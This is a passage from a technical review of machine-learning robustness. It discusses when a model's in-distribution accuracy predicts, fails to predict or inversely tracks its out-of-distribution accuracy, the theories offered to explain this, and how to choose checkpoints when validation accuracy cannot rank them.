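They count all but the last as showing inverse patterns, but these four cases aren't equally strong. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose makers paired birds and backgrounds to mislead models that use the background. Its OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of four combinations of bird and background, which can easily fall while average accuracy rises. CivilComments uses a worst-group score too. On Yearbook, the trade-off appears only at the top of the range, though a team choosing between its best models would be working in that range.

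WildTime-arXiv is probably the most persuasive case, because the shift is just the passage of time and the trade-off also appears between epochs of the same method. Some of the differences between methods have a simpler explanation, since methods that give rare classes more weight would be expected to lose some ID accuracy and regain it only where those classes have become more common.

### Are the inverse patterns real and do they matter?

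The ordinary Camelyon17 models differ so little in ID accuracy that Teney and colleagues had to enlarge the plots to see the decline. The decline is unlikely to be pure noise, because it appears in nearly all ten networks. But the ten retraining seeds barely changed the results, so the 1,000 models are closer to ten independent cases. The experiment also retrained only the last layer.

The similarity penalty makes the pattern easier to see, but Teney and colleagues chose its settings because they gave a wide range of ID accuracies, and an ordinary fine-tuning pipeline wouldn't normally produce such classifiers. They show that the frozen features allow classifiers with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy, which matters to someone designing a new training method. A team choosing among its own seeds and checkpoints can only pick from the models it has, so the ordinary Camelyon17 models and the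 five further datasets are better evidence for that team.

Teney and colleagues found some independent support in earlier papers, which often did not emphasise the inverse patterns in their results. Kaplun and colleagues had found a subset of CIFAR images on which models did worse as their ordinary accuracy rose. Another group's results showed an inverse trend on three language-inference benchmarks with severe shifts, but a positive trend on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

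The trade-off also depends on the networks and training methods used, so it is not a fixed property of a dataset. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge about the task have beaten the best ID and the best OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues reached.

The findings are compatible, since Wenzel compared finished models across architectures and Teney mostly followed individual models over time. Their advice is harder to reconcile. Choosing an architecture by ID accuracy may be sensible on most datasets, but choosing an epoch from a single run that way may not be. Teney and colleagues admit that it's hard to estimate how often inverse patterns occur. Saving and testing every checkpoint for Wenzel's 172 pairs would give a much better estimate.

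### Curved trends between subpopulations

A trend can also be regular without being straight. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, in which the training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, the training length and settings such as the learning rate. In the main experiments, 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the OOD test set was split equally. If a is a model's accuracy on the majority and b its accuracy on the minority, then

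ID accuracy = 0.9a + 0.1b

OOD accuracy = 0.5a + 0.5b

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang et al., 2023) plots models' accuracy on the minority subpopulation against their accuracy on the majority, and reports a curved band that it calls a "moon shape". The curve was strongest on three datasets with a spurious feature. In one of these, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The curve was slight on the three datasets where the minority was rare but not defined by a spurious feature. In a controlled experiment, strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data increased the curvature.

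In some parts of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. Suppose one model is one point more accurate than another on the majority and c points less accurate on the minority. By the two formulas, its ID accuracy is higher by 0.9 − 0.1c points and its OOD accuracy is higher by 0.5 − 0.5c points. Validation accuracy is therefore misleading when c is between 1 and 9, because the model has higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy.

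For example, a model with 90% accuracy on the majority and 60% on the minority has 87% ID and 75% OOD accuracy. A second model with 94% and 50% has 89.6% ID and 72% OOD accuracy. A team choosing by validation accuracy would take the second model, although it is three points worse on the balanced OOD data and ten points worse on the minority.

The trained models deviated substantially from the straight line between the two extreme models. Any point on that line is achievable by choosing at random which of the two models answers each image, because the accuracy on each group is then a weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

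Liang and colleagues also saw the moon shape each time they looked only at models trained for the same number of epochs, so the curve doesn't come from mixing short and long training runs. It appeared in models trained from scratch too. In Teney's ordinary Camelyon17 models, by contrast, the decline appeared as training went on.

Liang and colleagues see their work as extending Miller's, because the relation between ID and OOD accuracy is still precise. A team that knew the curve could estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, but assuming a straight line would be unsafe. Some methods estimate OOD accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree. Liang and colleagues found that these methods consistently overestimated OOD accuracy when the data had spurious correlations.

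### Wider searches and the choice of test domains

If earlier studies missed inverse patterns because they sampled too few kinds of model, a wider search should reveal more of them. Teney and colleagues cite Naganuma and colleagues' study of 20,000 models as support, but it supports only part of their case. In the steepening and flattening relations that Naganuma and colleagues found, OOD accuracy still rises or levels off as ID accuracy improves. They describe a negative correlation only on Colored MNIST, which was designed to produce one.

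In Colored MNIST, the task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes by shape, but each digit's colour also predicts the class. In the usual version, the colour matches the class 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. A model trained on the first two domains would, if it relied on colour alone, get about 85% right on ID data and 10% on the third domain.

Even on Colored MNIST, the result depends on which domains are in the training set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to the benchmark in two ways. When colour in the added domain predicted the class in the usual direction, standard methods still did far worse on their worst domain than on their median one. When the added domain reversed the relation, the gap was much smaller. Training data that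 contain both relations give a model less reason to rely on colour, and relying on colour then also lowers its ID validation accuracy.

The choice of pretrained weights can similarly blur the distinction between ID and OOD data. DomainBed, a standard collection for testing models on unseen domains, includes Colored MNIST, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the usual protocol because the formal definition of the problem requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned on sketches and then tested on photographs has already been trained on many photographs. A rising line on such a pair may partly reflect what the models learned in pretraining, so it is weaker evidence about a shift to images unlike anything in the pretraining data.

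## Why the trend holds under some shifts and reverses under others

No theorem guarantees that a model with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy will also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The falling trends on Camelyon17 and Waterbirds therefore need less explaining than the nearly perfect linear trends on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2. Several theories might explain the linear trends, and each also implies when they should weaken or reverse.

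### What the classical bounds allow

The classical results on learning under distribution shift have the form

|acc_in(f) − acc_out(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the ID and OOD distributions and d is some distance between them. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. "Model f answers correctly" is such an event, so its probability can't change by more than that distance.

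Suppose the distance is 0.15 and three models have ID accuracies of 88%, 90% and 92%. The bound allows OOD accuracies of 80%, 82% and 84%, but it also allows 95%, 85% and 77%, which reverses the ranking. The bound limits each model's gap between ID and OOD accuracy separately and does not restrict how the gaps of different models compare.

For many real shifts the bound is even weaker. If the stain alone identifies which hospital a tissue slide came from, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any OOD accuracy. Later versions of the bound count only events that the classifiers under study can produce, which makes the distance smaller but still gives a band around equal ID and OOD accuracy.

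### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues proposed a simple model in which a line does appear. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input x has d features, whose means are μ for one class and −μ for the other, and every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, and its accuracy on the probit scale is

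probit(ID) = θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)

This is the strength of the signal in the direction of θ, divided by the noise. The shift changes the class mean to αμ + βΔ and the noise to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these values gives

probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + (β/(γσ)) × (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is small when there are many features, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Its factor θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d.

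Miller and colleagues' simulation used 100,000 features with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032, which typically makes the second term about 0.05. A classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy has a probit of 2, so its OOD probit should be 1.4, which is 91.9% accuracy, plus or minus slightly less than one percentage point. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

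The Gaussian model has two classes, and its line always passes through 50% accuracy on both distributions. The ImageNet-V2 line that Andreassen's team fitted gives 38% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy, so the Gaussian model can't fully explain it.

### What breaks the Gaussian model's line

A line appears in this model only if the shift treats all directions in much the same way. More generally, suppose the noise has covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. If the shift multiplies the whole of Σ by one constant, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor and the line survives. If the shift adds independent noise of variance s² to every feature, the noise variance of a classifier grows by the factor

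1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ)

This factor is the same for all classifiers only if Σ already had equal, independent noise in every feature.

For example, suppose one feature has a noise variance of 0.5 and another has 0.005, and the shift adds 0.125 to both. This multiplies the noise variance by 1.25 for a classifier that uses only the first feature and by 26 for one that uses only the second. If both classifiers have 97.7% ID validation accuracy, the first gets 96.3% OOD and the second 65.3%.

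Miller and colleagues simulated a case of this kind with 500 features, ten of which had very little noise. Relying on those ten improved ID accuracy but made a classifier fragile. Only classifiers with a strong penalty on the squared size of their weights did well OOD; penalizing the absolute size didn't help. The same reasoning led to their noise test on CIFAR-10, where matching the covariance of the noise to that of the images restored most of the linear fit.

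For the trend to hold, the direction of the shift also has to be unrelated to the classifiers. If someone who knows the weights θ chooses Δ to point against them, θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is no longer small. In the simulation, a targeted shift with 3% of the usual length lowers the targeted classifier's probit by 0.47. For a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy, this lowers OOD accuracy from 91.9% to about 82%.

Pretraining can have the opposite effect, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted one. OOD accuracy improved and ID accuracy got worse, and the models trained with each amount of extra data fell roughly on their own line. They suggest that pretrained models follow a separate line on the camera-trap photos for a similar reason. ImageNet shows objects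 from many viewpoints, which may help at new camera sites, but it contains little that would help with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

ImageNet models can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on the ID data, since the ten classes also occur in ImageNet. These zero-shot models formed a line closer to equal ID and OOD accuracy than the line of the CIFAR-10 models, but still below equal accuracy. Training on the ID data therefore seems to cause part of the usual drop, and the rest comes from the new test images being harder for current models.

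### Models that make similar mistakes

An earlier model by Recht and colleagues, whose team had rebuilt the ImageNet test set, explains the line without any features. Each image has a difficulty h, which varies from image to image with mean m and standard deviation s. Each model has a skill k and gets an image right with probability Φ(k − h), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Its accuracy is then Φ((k − m)/√(1 + s²)). If the new test has a different mean m′ and standard deviation s′, then

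probit(OOD) = √((1 + s²)/(1 + s′²)) × probit(ID) + (m − m′)/√(1 + s′²)

This is an exact line, and harder images shift it downwards. But in this model, classifiers differ only in a single number, their skill. Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy must have the same skill, so they would always have the same OOD accuracy too.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, used a weaker assumption. They noticed that a less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong, and they call the probability that this happens the dominance probability. If it is zero for every pair of models, each model gets right everything that less accurate models get right.

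Ordering alone does not guarantee a linear trend under shift. Suppose three ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of the images, the better two on a further 10%, and only the best on another 10%. A shift changes the sizes of these groups. If they become 52%, 8% and 8%, the accuracies are 52%, 60% and 68%, which still fall on a straight line when plotted against ID accuracy. If they become 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line between the other two.

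Mania and Sra also require the two distributions to be close in a particular sense. For any three models, consider a group of images that some of them get right and others get wrong. If its share is p before the shift and q after it, they require

(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

with small constants δ₁, δ₂, ν₁ and ν₂. The condition ignores images that all three get right or all three get wrong, since changes in those shares move all three points up or down together. The condition can therefore hold for distributions that look very different by the classical measures.

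For ordered models with accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, the distance of the middle one from the line between the other two is then at most

((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) × 2(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁), plus a small term in ν₁ and ν₂

Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. Every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 satisfied the closeness condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. If three ordered models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one can then be at most 5.5 points from the line.

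They also show that closeness alone isn't enough for the trend to hold. If three models with those accuracies made their mistakes independently, a shift that satisfies the same condition could change the accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model would fall from second place to last, 16.3 points below the line.

### How much room model similarity leaves

The guarantee permits larger deviations from a line than ImageNet models showed. When Mania and Sra allowed dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, models at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy could be 4.2 points from the best line through them. The ImageNet models were never more than about one point from the line on the probit scale.

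The conditions also allow models with equal ID accuracy to differ OOD. Suppose only the first of two such models is right on 5% of all images, and only the second is right on another 5%. Under limits of the size measured on ImageNet-V2, one of these groups could grow to 7.7% and the other shrink to 2.95%, so the models would differ by 4.75 points OOD.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the closeness condition holds only with δ₂ = 1.7, which gives only a weak guarantee. The linear trend is still nearly perfect, so the conditions are sufficient for a line but evidently not necessary. Mania and Sra note that only groups with a share of at most 3% need such a large δ₂.

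The hundred BERT models that McCoy et al. fine-tuned agreed on most ordinary test pairs but differed widely on HANS. A kind of example that was rare in the ID data was very common in HANS, so the closeness condition failed.

The pretrained models above the line seem instead to violate the similarity condition that Mania and Sra's proof assumes. Andreassen and colleagues found that models at the peak of their effective robustness made predictions very unlike those of standard models. Mania and Sra had guessed that the zero-shot CLIP model is robust for this reason, but they left the analysis to later work. They also don't know whether ordinary models make such similar predictions because of shared training data, the kinds of network people use or something else.

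Dissimilarity allows a model to leave the line, but the model could as easily end up below the line as above it. Dissimilarity also doesn't explain what a robust model does differently.

### A reversal with two features

A small example shows how the same classifiers can produce both a rising trend and a falling one. Suppose each input has a core feature, with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a spurious feature, with means of +0.75 and −0.75. Both features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shift flips the spurious feature's sign, so it points to the wrong class.

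A linear classifier can weight the features by cos θ and sin θ, where θ is an angle between 0° (only the core feature) and 90° (only the spurious one). The noise in its score always has a standard deviation of 1, so

ID accuracy = Φ(cos θ + 0.75 sin θ)

OOD accuracy = Φ(cos θ − 0.75 sin θ)

The last column of the table shows a milder shift, in which the spurious feature keeps its sign but has half the strength (0.375 instead of 0.75).

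| Angle θ | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, sign flipped | OOD accuracy, strength halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (spurious feature only) | 77.3% | 22.7% | 64.6% |
| 60° | 87.5% | 44.1% | 79.5% |
| 36.9° (best ID accuracy) | 89.4% | 63.7% | 84.7% |
| 20° | 88.4% | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| 0° (core feature only) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A classifier that starts near 90°, relying heavily on the spurious feature, improves on both distributions as it learns to use the core feature, until its ID accuracy peaks at 36.9°. Below that angle, OOD accuracy keeps rising but ID accuracy falls. In this example, the classifier with the best ID accuracy is 20 points less accurate OOD than the one that ignores the spurious feature.

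Fine-tuning can reach the same classifier from the opposite direction. If pretraining gave the model a good core feature and little reliance on the spurious one, it starts near 0° and moves up to 36.9° as it fits the ID data. Its ID accuracy rises from 84.1% to 89.4% while its OOD accuracy falls from 84.1% to 63.7%. In the other run, ID and OOD accuracy rise together.

ID accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum, so models with very different angles can have the same ID accuracy. At both 26.9° and 46.9° it is 89.1%, a third of a percentage point below the best, but OOD accuracy is 71.0% at 26.9° and 55.4% at 46.9°.

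Under the milder shift, which halves the strength of the spurious feature, the best ID classifier gets 84.7% OOD, one point less than the best possible 85.7%. It beats the classifier that ignores the spurious feature, because a weakened feature is still useful. ID and OOD accuracy trade off only at angles between the best OOD angle, 20.6°, and the best ID angle. If the shift had weakened both features by half, the two angles would be the same and there would be no trade-off.

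The example leaves out differences in general skill between real models. A weaker network might extract both features with more noise, making its probits 40% smaller. At 36.9° it would get 77.3% ID and 58.3% OOD accuracy, compared with 89.4% and 63.7% for the stronger network. A plot of weak and strong networks can therefore show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy under the same shift that makes the two move in opposite directions during a single fine-tuning run.

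### When one more feature helps ID and hurts OOD

Teney and colleagues give a theoretical analysis in which a spurious feature doesn't need to change sign. They use linear regression, where a model predicts a number y and the loss is the squared error. The core features determine y, up to some noise, in the same way in both distributions. Each spurious feature is a noisy copy of y:

x_spu = y + α × noise

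The value of α differs between the ID and OOD data. When one more spurious feature is added to a given set and the best regression is refitted on ID data, the ID loss always falls, because the new feature contains information about y that the others lack. The OOD loss rises if α² changes by more than a certain threshold between the ID and OOD data.

A case with one core feature is easy to work out. Let y = x_core + ε, where ε has variance 1. A regression on x_core alone has a loss of 1 on both distributions. Now add a spurious feature whose noise also has variance 1, with α = 1 on the ID data. The best regression gives each feature a weight of one half, and its error is half of ε minus half of the spurious noise. The loss is then

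0.25 + 0.25α²

The ID loss is 0.5, half of what it was. The OOD loss is above 1 when α² is greater than 3, reaching 1.25 at α = 2 and 2.5 at α = 3. If the feature becomes cleaner instead, the OOD loss also falls, so in this case only a noisier feature does harm.

This result shows that a trade-off is possible in a very simple setting, but it can't show how often trade-offs occur. The analysis compares finished regressions with different sets of features, whereas a fine-tuned network can gradually change how much it relies on each feature. Teney and colleagues say the conclusion also holds for classification.

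They suggest that the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy depends on the size of the shift. A mild shift makes few features misleading, so OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. A larger shift makes more features misleading, which can break or reverse the correlation, and an extreme shift leaves every model with low OOD accuracy. They call this ordering rather informal. The CIFAR-10 noise test suggests that other properties of the shift also matter, since the two kinds of noise had similar magnitudes.

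Teney and colleagues don't expect larger datasets to remove the problem. If one class appears mostly against one background, more images from the same source will have the same bias.

### Noisy labels and nuisance features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that more data can raise a model's ID accuracy while lowering its OOD accuracy if the model fits mislabelled examples. In the paper's theory, the true label depends only on a few signal features, and the shift changes only nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task.

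A model that fits every label in a noisy training set has to give the wrong answer on each mislabelled example. The signal features point to the right answer on those examples, so the model must use other features that distinguish them. It therefore puts weight on many nuisance features, which do little harm on in-distribution data because their effects mostly cancel. The effects can add up under a shift that changes these features systematically.

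For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = (nτγ − C)² / (2nσ²M²)

The terms have the following meanings:

- n is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses.
- τ and M are the smallest and largest of its weights on them, in absolute value.
- γ is how far the shift moves these features against the classifier's weights, on average.
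- σ measures how much the shift varies from one example to the next.
- C is the largest score that the classifier gives to any example before the shift.

The shift lowers the score by at least nτγ on average, and the theorem applies when nτγ is more than C. Suppose a classifier has 100 nuisance weights of 0.1, with γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 1.5. The average drop is 2.5, and a drop of that size would make any positive score negative. Γ is 2, so at least 86% of the positive predictions flip. With 200 such weights and the same C, nearly all the positive predictions flip. With 50, the average drop is only 1.25, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

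Real classifiers give some examples very high scores, so Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of their result that counts only low-scoring examples. They also prove that fitting label noise can produce large nuisance weights, but this proof covers only the smallest-weight linear model that fits every label exactly.

The theory was checked in a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. In-distribution accuracy rose and out-of-distribution accuracy fell. With correct labels, both rose.

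The simulation favours the theory, though, because the researchers chose the average shift to oppose the weights of the classifier they had just trained. Shifts caused by a new hospital or camera are not chosen this way. If the shift's direction were unrelated to the weights, its effects on different features would mostly cancel, and the total would grow with √n instead of n. When the researchers varied the angle between the shift and the worst direction, the trend was negative within 45° and became positive as the angle approached 90°. In practice, a spurious feature could make the shift oppose the weights, since models trained on the same data tend to give that feature a weight of the same sign.

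### Noisy labels in fine-tuned satellite models

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on coloured digits. They trained small networks of different widths until each network fitted every training label, then tested them on data where colour was less closely linked to the class. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when few training labels were wrong and negatively correlated when many were.

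In their second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned about 400 versions of ImageNet-pretrained networks (four ResNets and a DenseNet) on satellite images, varying the learning rate, weight decay and layer widths. The training set had five classes, and 90% of its images came from a region paired with their class, so that smokestacks, for example, were mostly in Europe. The researchers also corrupted each label with probability 0.5. The OOD test was the original FMoW-WILDS test set of later images, in which they had not paired classes with regions.

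| Training data and fit | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, regions paired with classes, every training label fitted | Negative |
| Noisy labels, regions paired with classes, not every label fitted | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Clean labels, regions paired with classes, every label fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, no pairing | Almost none |

On these images, neither the noise nor the pairing was enough to reverse the trend. Models that were stopped early, narrower or more strongly regularised did not fit all the wrong labels, and their trend stayed positive. Sanyal and colleagues conjecture that training on noisy labels always weakens the trend somewhat, and weakens it most once the model fits all of them.

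The experiment changes one factor at a time, so it is better evidence about causes than a plot of existing models. But it corrupts labels with a probability of 0.5, and few carefully labelled datasets would be nearly that noisy. The results don't show whether a few per cent of wrong labels would matter in a typical fine-tuning run.

The positive trend with clean labels may be consistent with the two-feature example, where a spurious feature alone causes a reversal. The satellite models differed in width and architecture as well as in their settings, so differences in general skill could have produced a rising trend that hid a smaller trade-off, as in the comparison of weak and strong networks. Sanyal and colleagues didn't plot the checkpoints of single runs, which would show whether that happened.

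### Which predictions researchers have tested on fine-tuned models

Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers, while the tests on fine-tuned networks mainly check whether the predicted trends appear.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence from fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Pretraining on data related to the shift can move models off the line | Mixed: Miller and colleagues saw it on camera-trap photos and not on satellite images |
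| Gaussian model | The line weakens if the shift changes the shape of the noise | The CIFAR-10 noise test did not look at fine-tuned models separately |
| Model similarity | Models off the line make different mistakes from ordinary ones | Supported by Andreassen and colleagues, on image classifiers |
| Spurious features | Using a feature that changes under the shift lowers ID loss and raises OOD loss | Teney and colleagues saw falling trends but did not measure which features the models used |
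| Noisy labels | Fitting wrong labels can turn the trend negative | Supported by Sanyal and colleagues, at a very high noise rate |

Model similarity is probably the explanation that has been tested most directly, because Andreassen's team measured similarity itself. As fine-tuning went on, the models' predictions became more like those of ordinary networks and their effective robustness disappeared, which fits the theory.

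The falling trends in fine-tuned BERT and ResNet-50 models could have causes other than spurious features, such as feature distortion. For example, the CivilComments trade-off appeared with full fine-tuning but hardly at all with linear probing, so fine-tuning could have increased the model's reliance on a misleading feature or damaged a useful one. Sanyal and colleagues measured nuisance weights only in their linear simulation, so we don't know whether the fine-tuned satellite models used more nuisance features.

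In the two-feature example, a fixed classifier's OOD accuracy also depends on how much the spurious feature changes. Its OOD probit, cos θ + s sin θ, is linear in s, the feature's strength after the shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes. Across five runs with different seeds, ID and OOD accuracy on the worst-off group were not strongly correlated, but OOD accuracy had a strong linear relationship with a parameter that sets the size of the shift. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teams also rarely know in advance how large the shift will be.

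## Choosing a checkpoint when validation accuracy cannot rank them

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a tumour classifier ten times, and every run classifies 98.4% to 98.8% of held-out patches correctly. The team must choose one run for another hospital, from which it has no labelled slides. The choice could matter a lot, because on Camelyon17, models with equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy differed by tens of points at a new hospital. Validation accuracy can't identify the best run for that hospital, and Teney and colleagues' results suggest it may even favour a worse one.

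The team could collect labels from another hospital or look for a signal that needs no labels. It could also average the runs' weights, as in a model soup, instead of choosing one run.

### Labels from a further domain

The most direct remedy is a second validation set from neither the training distribution nor the place where the team will use the model. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) provide such an out-of-distribution validation set for most of their datasets. For the camera-trap photos, it contains about 15,000 images from 32 cameras that are in neither the training set nor the test set. For each hyperparameter setting, they keep the epoch that scores best on this set, then choose the setting whose best epoch scores highest.

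They also tuned the same models in the usual way, on ID validation data. The table gives the average results of both methods, with the ID-tuned figure first in each cell.

| Dataset | Measure | ID result | OOD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 98.7% / 93.2% | 65.8% / 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 47.2% / 47.0% | 29.8% / 31.0% |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 58.0% / 57.4% | 31.9% / 32.8% |
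| Amazon reviews | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 72.0% / 71.9% | 53.8% / 53.8% |
| Py150 (code completion) | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.6% / 75.4% | 67.9% / 67.9% |

Using the OOD validation set never worsened OOD results here, but it made a clear difference only on Camelyon17, where it raised OOD accuracy by 4.5 points. Even that gain is uncertain. Each Camelyon17 figure averages ten runs, whose OOD accuracies had standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points. Assuming the two groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. ID accuracy also fell by 5.5 points, and OOD accuracy remained more than 20 points below it.

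### Selection rules in DomainBed

A team that can't get labels from a new domain may be able to imitate one, if its training data come from several sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced DomainBed, compared three ways to choose a model:

- **Training-domain validation** pools held-out data from all the training domains and keeps the most accurate model. This is ordinary selection by ID accuracy, and it assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
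- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains one model per training domain, each time holding that domain out and testing on it. The team averages these scores for each hyperparameter setting, picks the best setting and retrains on all the domains. The method assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, but it gives a rough idea of how much better selection could be.

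They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and applied all three rules. The table shows OOD accuracy for ordinary training. The last column leaves out Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average of seven datasets | Average without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 85.7% | 47.2% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
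| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 83.3% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 87.1% | 52.7% | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Plain ID selection beat leave-one-domain-out, although most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so holding one out for testing leaves two, and each cross-validation model then learns from a single domain. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the method because of this loss of training data and because the number of models to train grows with the number of domains. It uses a separate OOD validation set instead, as WILDS does. Leave-one-domain-out is probably more sensible for a team with data from hundreds of cameras than for one with data from three hospitals.

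Test-domain validation did two points better, which suggests that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had trained better models than the ones ID selection chose. They don't conclude that ID selection is the right method.

### Which measurements predict OOD accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues tested several signals for predicting the OOD accuracy of their fine-tuned networks. A network's average accuracy on the task's other OOD datasets predicted its accuracy on the target dataset even better than ID accuracy did. In DomainNet, for example, a network fine-tuned on sketches and intended for photos would get its score from the other four styles.

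They also checked whether each signal adds information beyond ID accuracy by correlating it with a measure similar to effective robustness. Held-out OOD accuracy still carried significant information after this adjustment for ID accuracy, so it may help a team choose between checkpoints with equal ID accuracy.

Artificially corrupted images are an easy substitute for OOD data because a team can make them from its own validation set. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy on the corrupted images correlated strongly with OOD accuracy but added little predictive information after they adjusted for ID accuracy. The same was true of accuracy on adversarial images. Calibration on ID data, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, did not predict OOD accuracy.

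This is good evidence for collecting real shifted data, but the study compared architectures and training settings, not seeds of one pipeline, so it doesn't show how well held-out OOD accuracy separates near-identical runs. It also averaged over several shifted datasets where possible, and many teams would have only one.

### How much one shift can tell about another

To know whether accuracy on an OOD validation set predicts accuracy at the new hospital, a team needs labels from that hospital. If it had those labels, it could use them to choose a checkpoint directly.

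A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies on the validation domain have a standard deviation of σ_val, and those on the new domain σ_new. Let r be the correlation between the two, and let σ_noise be the measurement error from a finite validation set. If everything is roughly normal, the candidate with the best validation score beats the average candidate on the new domain by

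gain ≈ m × r × σ_new × σ_val / √(σ_val² + σ_noise²)

On the validation set, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by m × √(σ_val² + σ_noise²), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws for n candidates, or about 1.54 for ten.

Suppose the runs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points on both the labelled domain and the new one, and r is the correlation between the two accuracies. With 500 labelled images, the noise in each run's measured accuracy is about 1 point if two runs typically differ in correctness on 10% of the images and errors on different images are independent. The run that scores highest out of ten then appears to be 3.4 points better than average. Its real advantage on the new domain is 2.8 points if r is 1, 1.4 points if r is 0.5, and zero if r is zero. If r is −0.5, it is 1.4 points worse than average. Labelling more images reduces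 the noise but doesn't change r.

There is little reason to assume r is high for any particular pair of shifts. In D'Amour's BERT experiments, a run's score on one stress test was mostly a poor predictor of its score on another. In Buades and Lisani's merging experiments, searching on one shifted dataset did improve accuracy on others, but sometimes greatly reduced it on ordinary ImageNet.

Researchers can design an informative validation shift. In one set of experiments, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) gives the validation environment a spurious correlation whose strength is between those of the training and test environments. In practice, a team could do this only if it knew which correlation would change and in which direction.

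### Tuning on the shift used for the test

Choosing models by their accuracy on the test domain overstates how robust a method will be, sometimes by enough to change which method looks best. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models on the test domain of Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used validation data from the training domains instead, IRM reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Across all seven datasets, IRM was 0.3 points ahead with test-domain selection and 1.0 point behind with training-domain validation.

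They selected on 20% of the test domain and measured accuracy on the other 80%, so the advantage comes from knowing what the shift looks like, not from reusing the same images. A team can't know this before it has used the model there. They also allowed only one look at the test domain per hyperparameter setting and no early stopping. Without some such limit, a researcher could train on the test domain.

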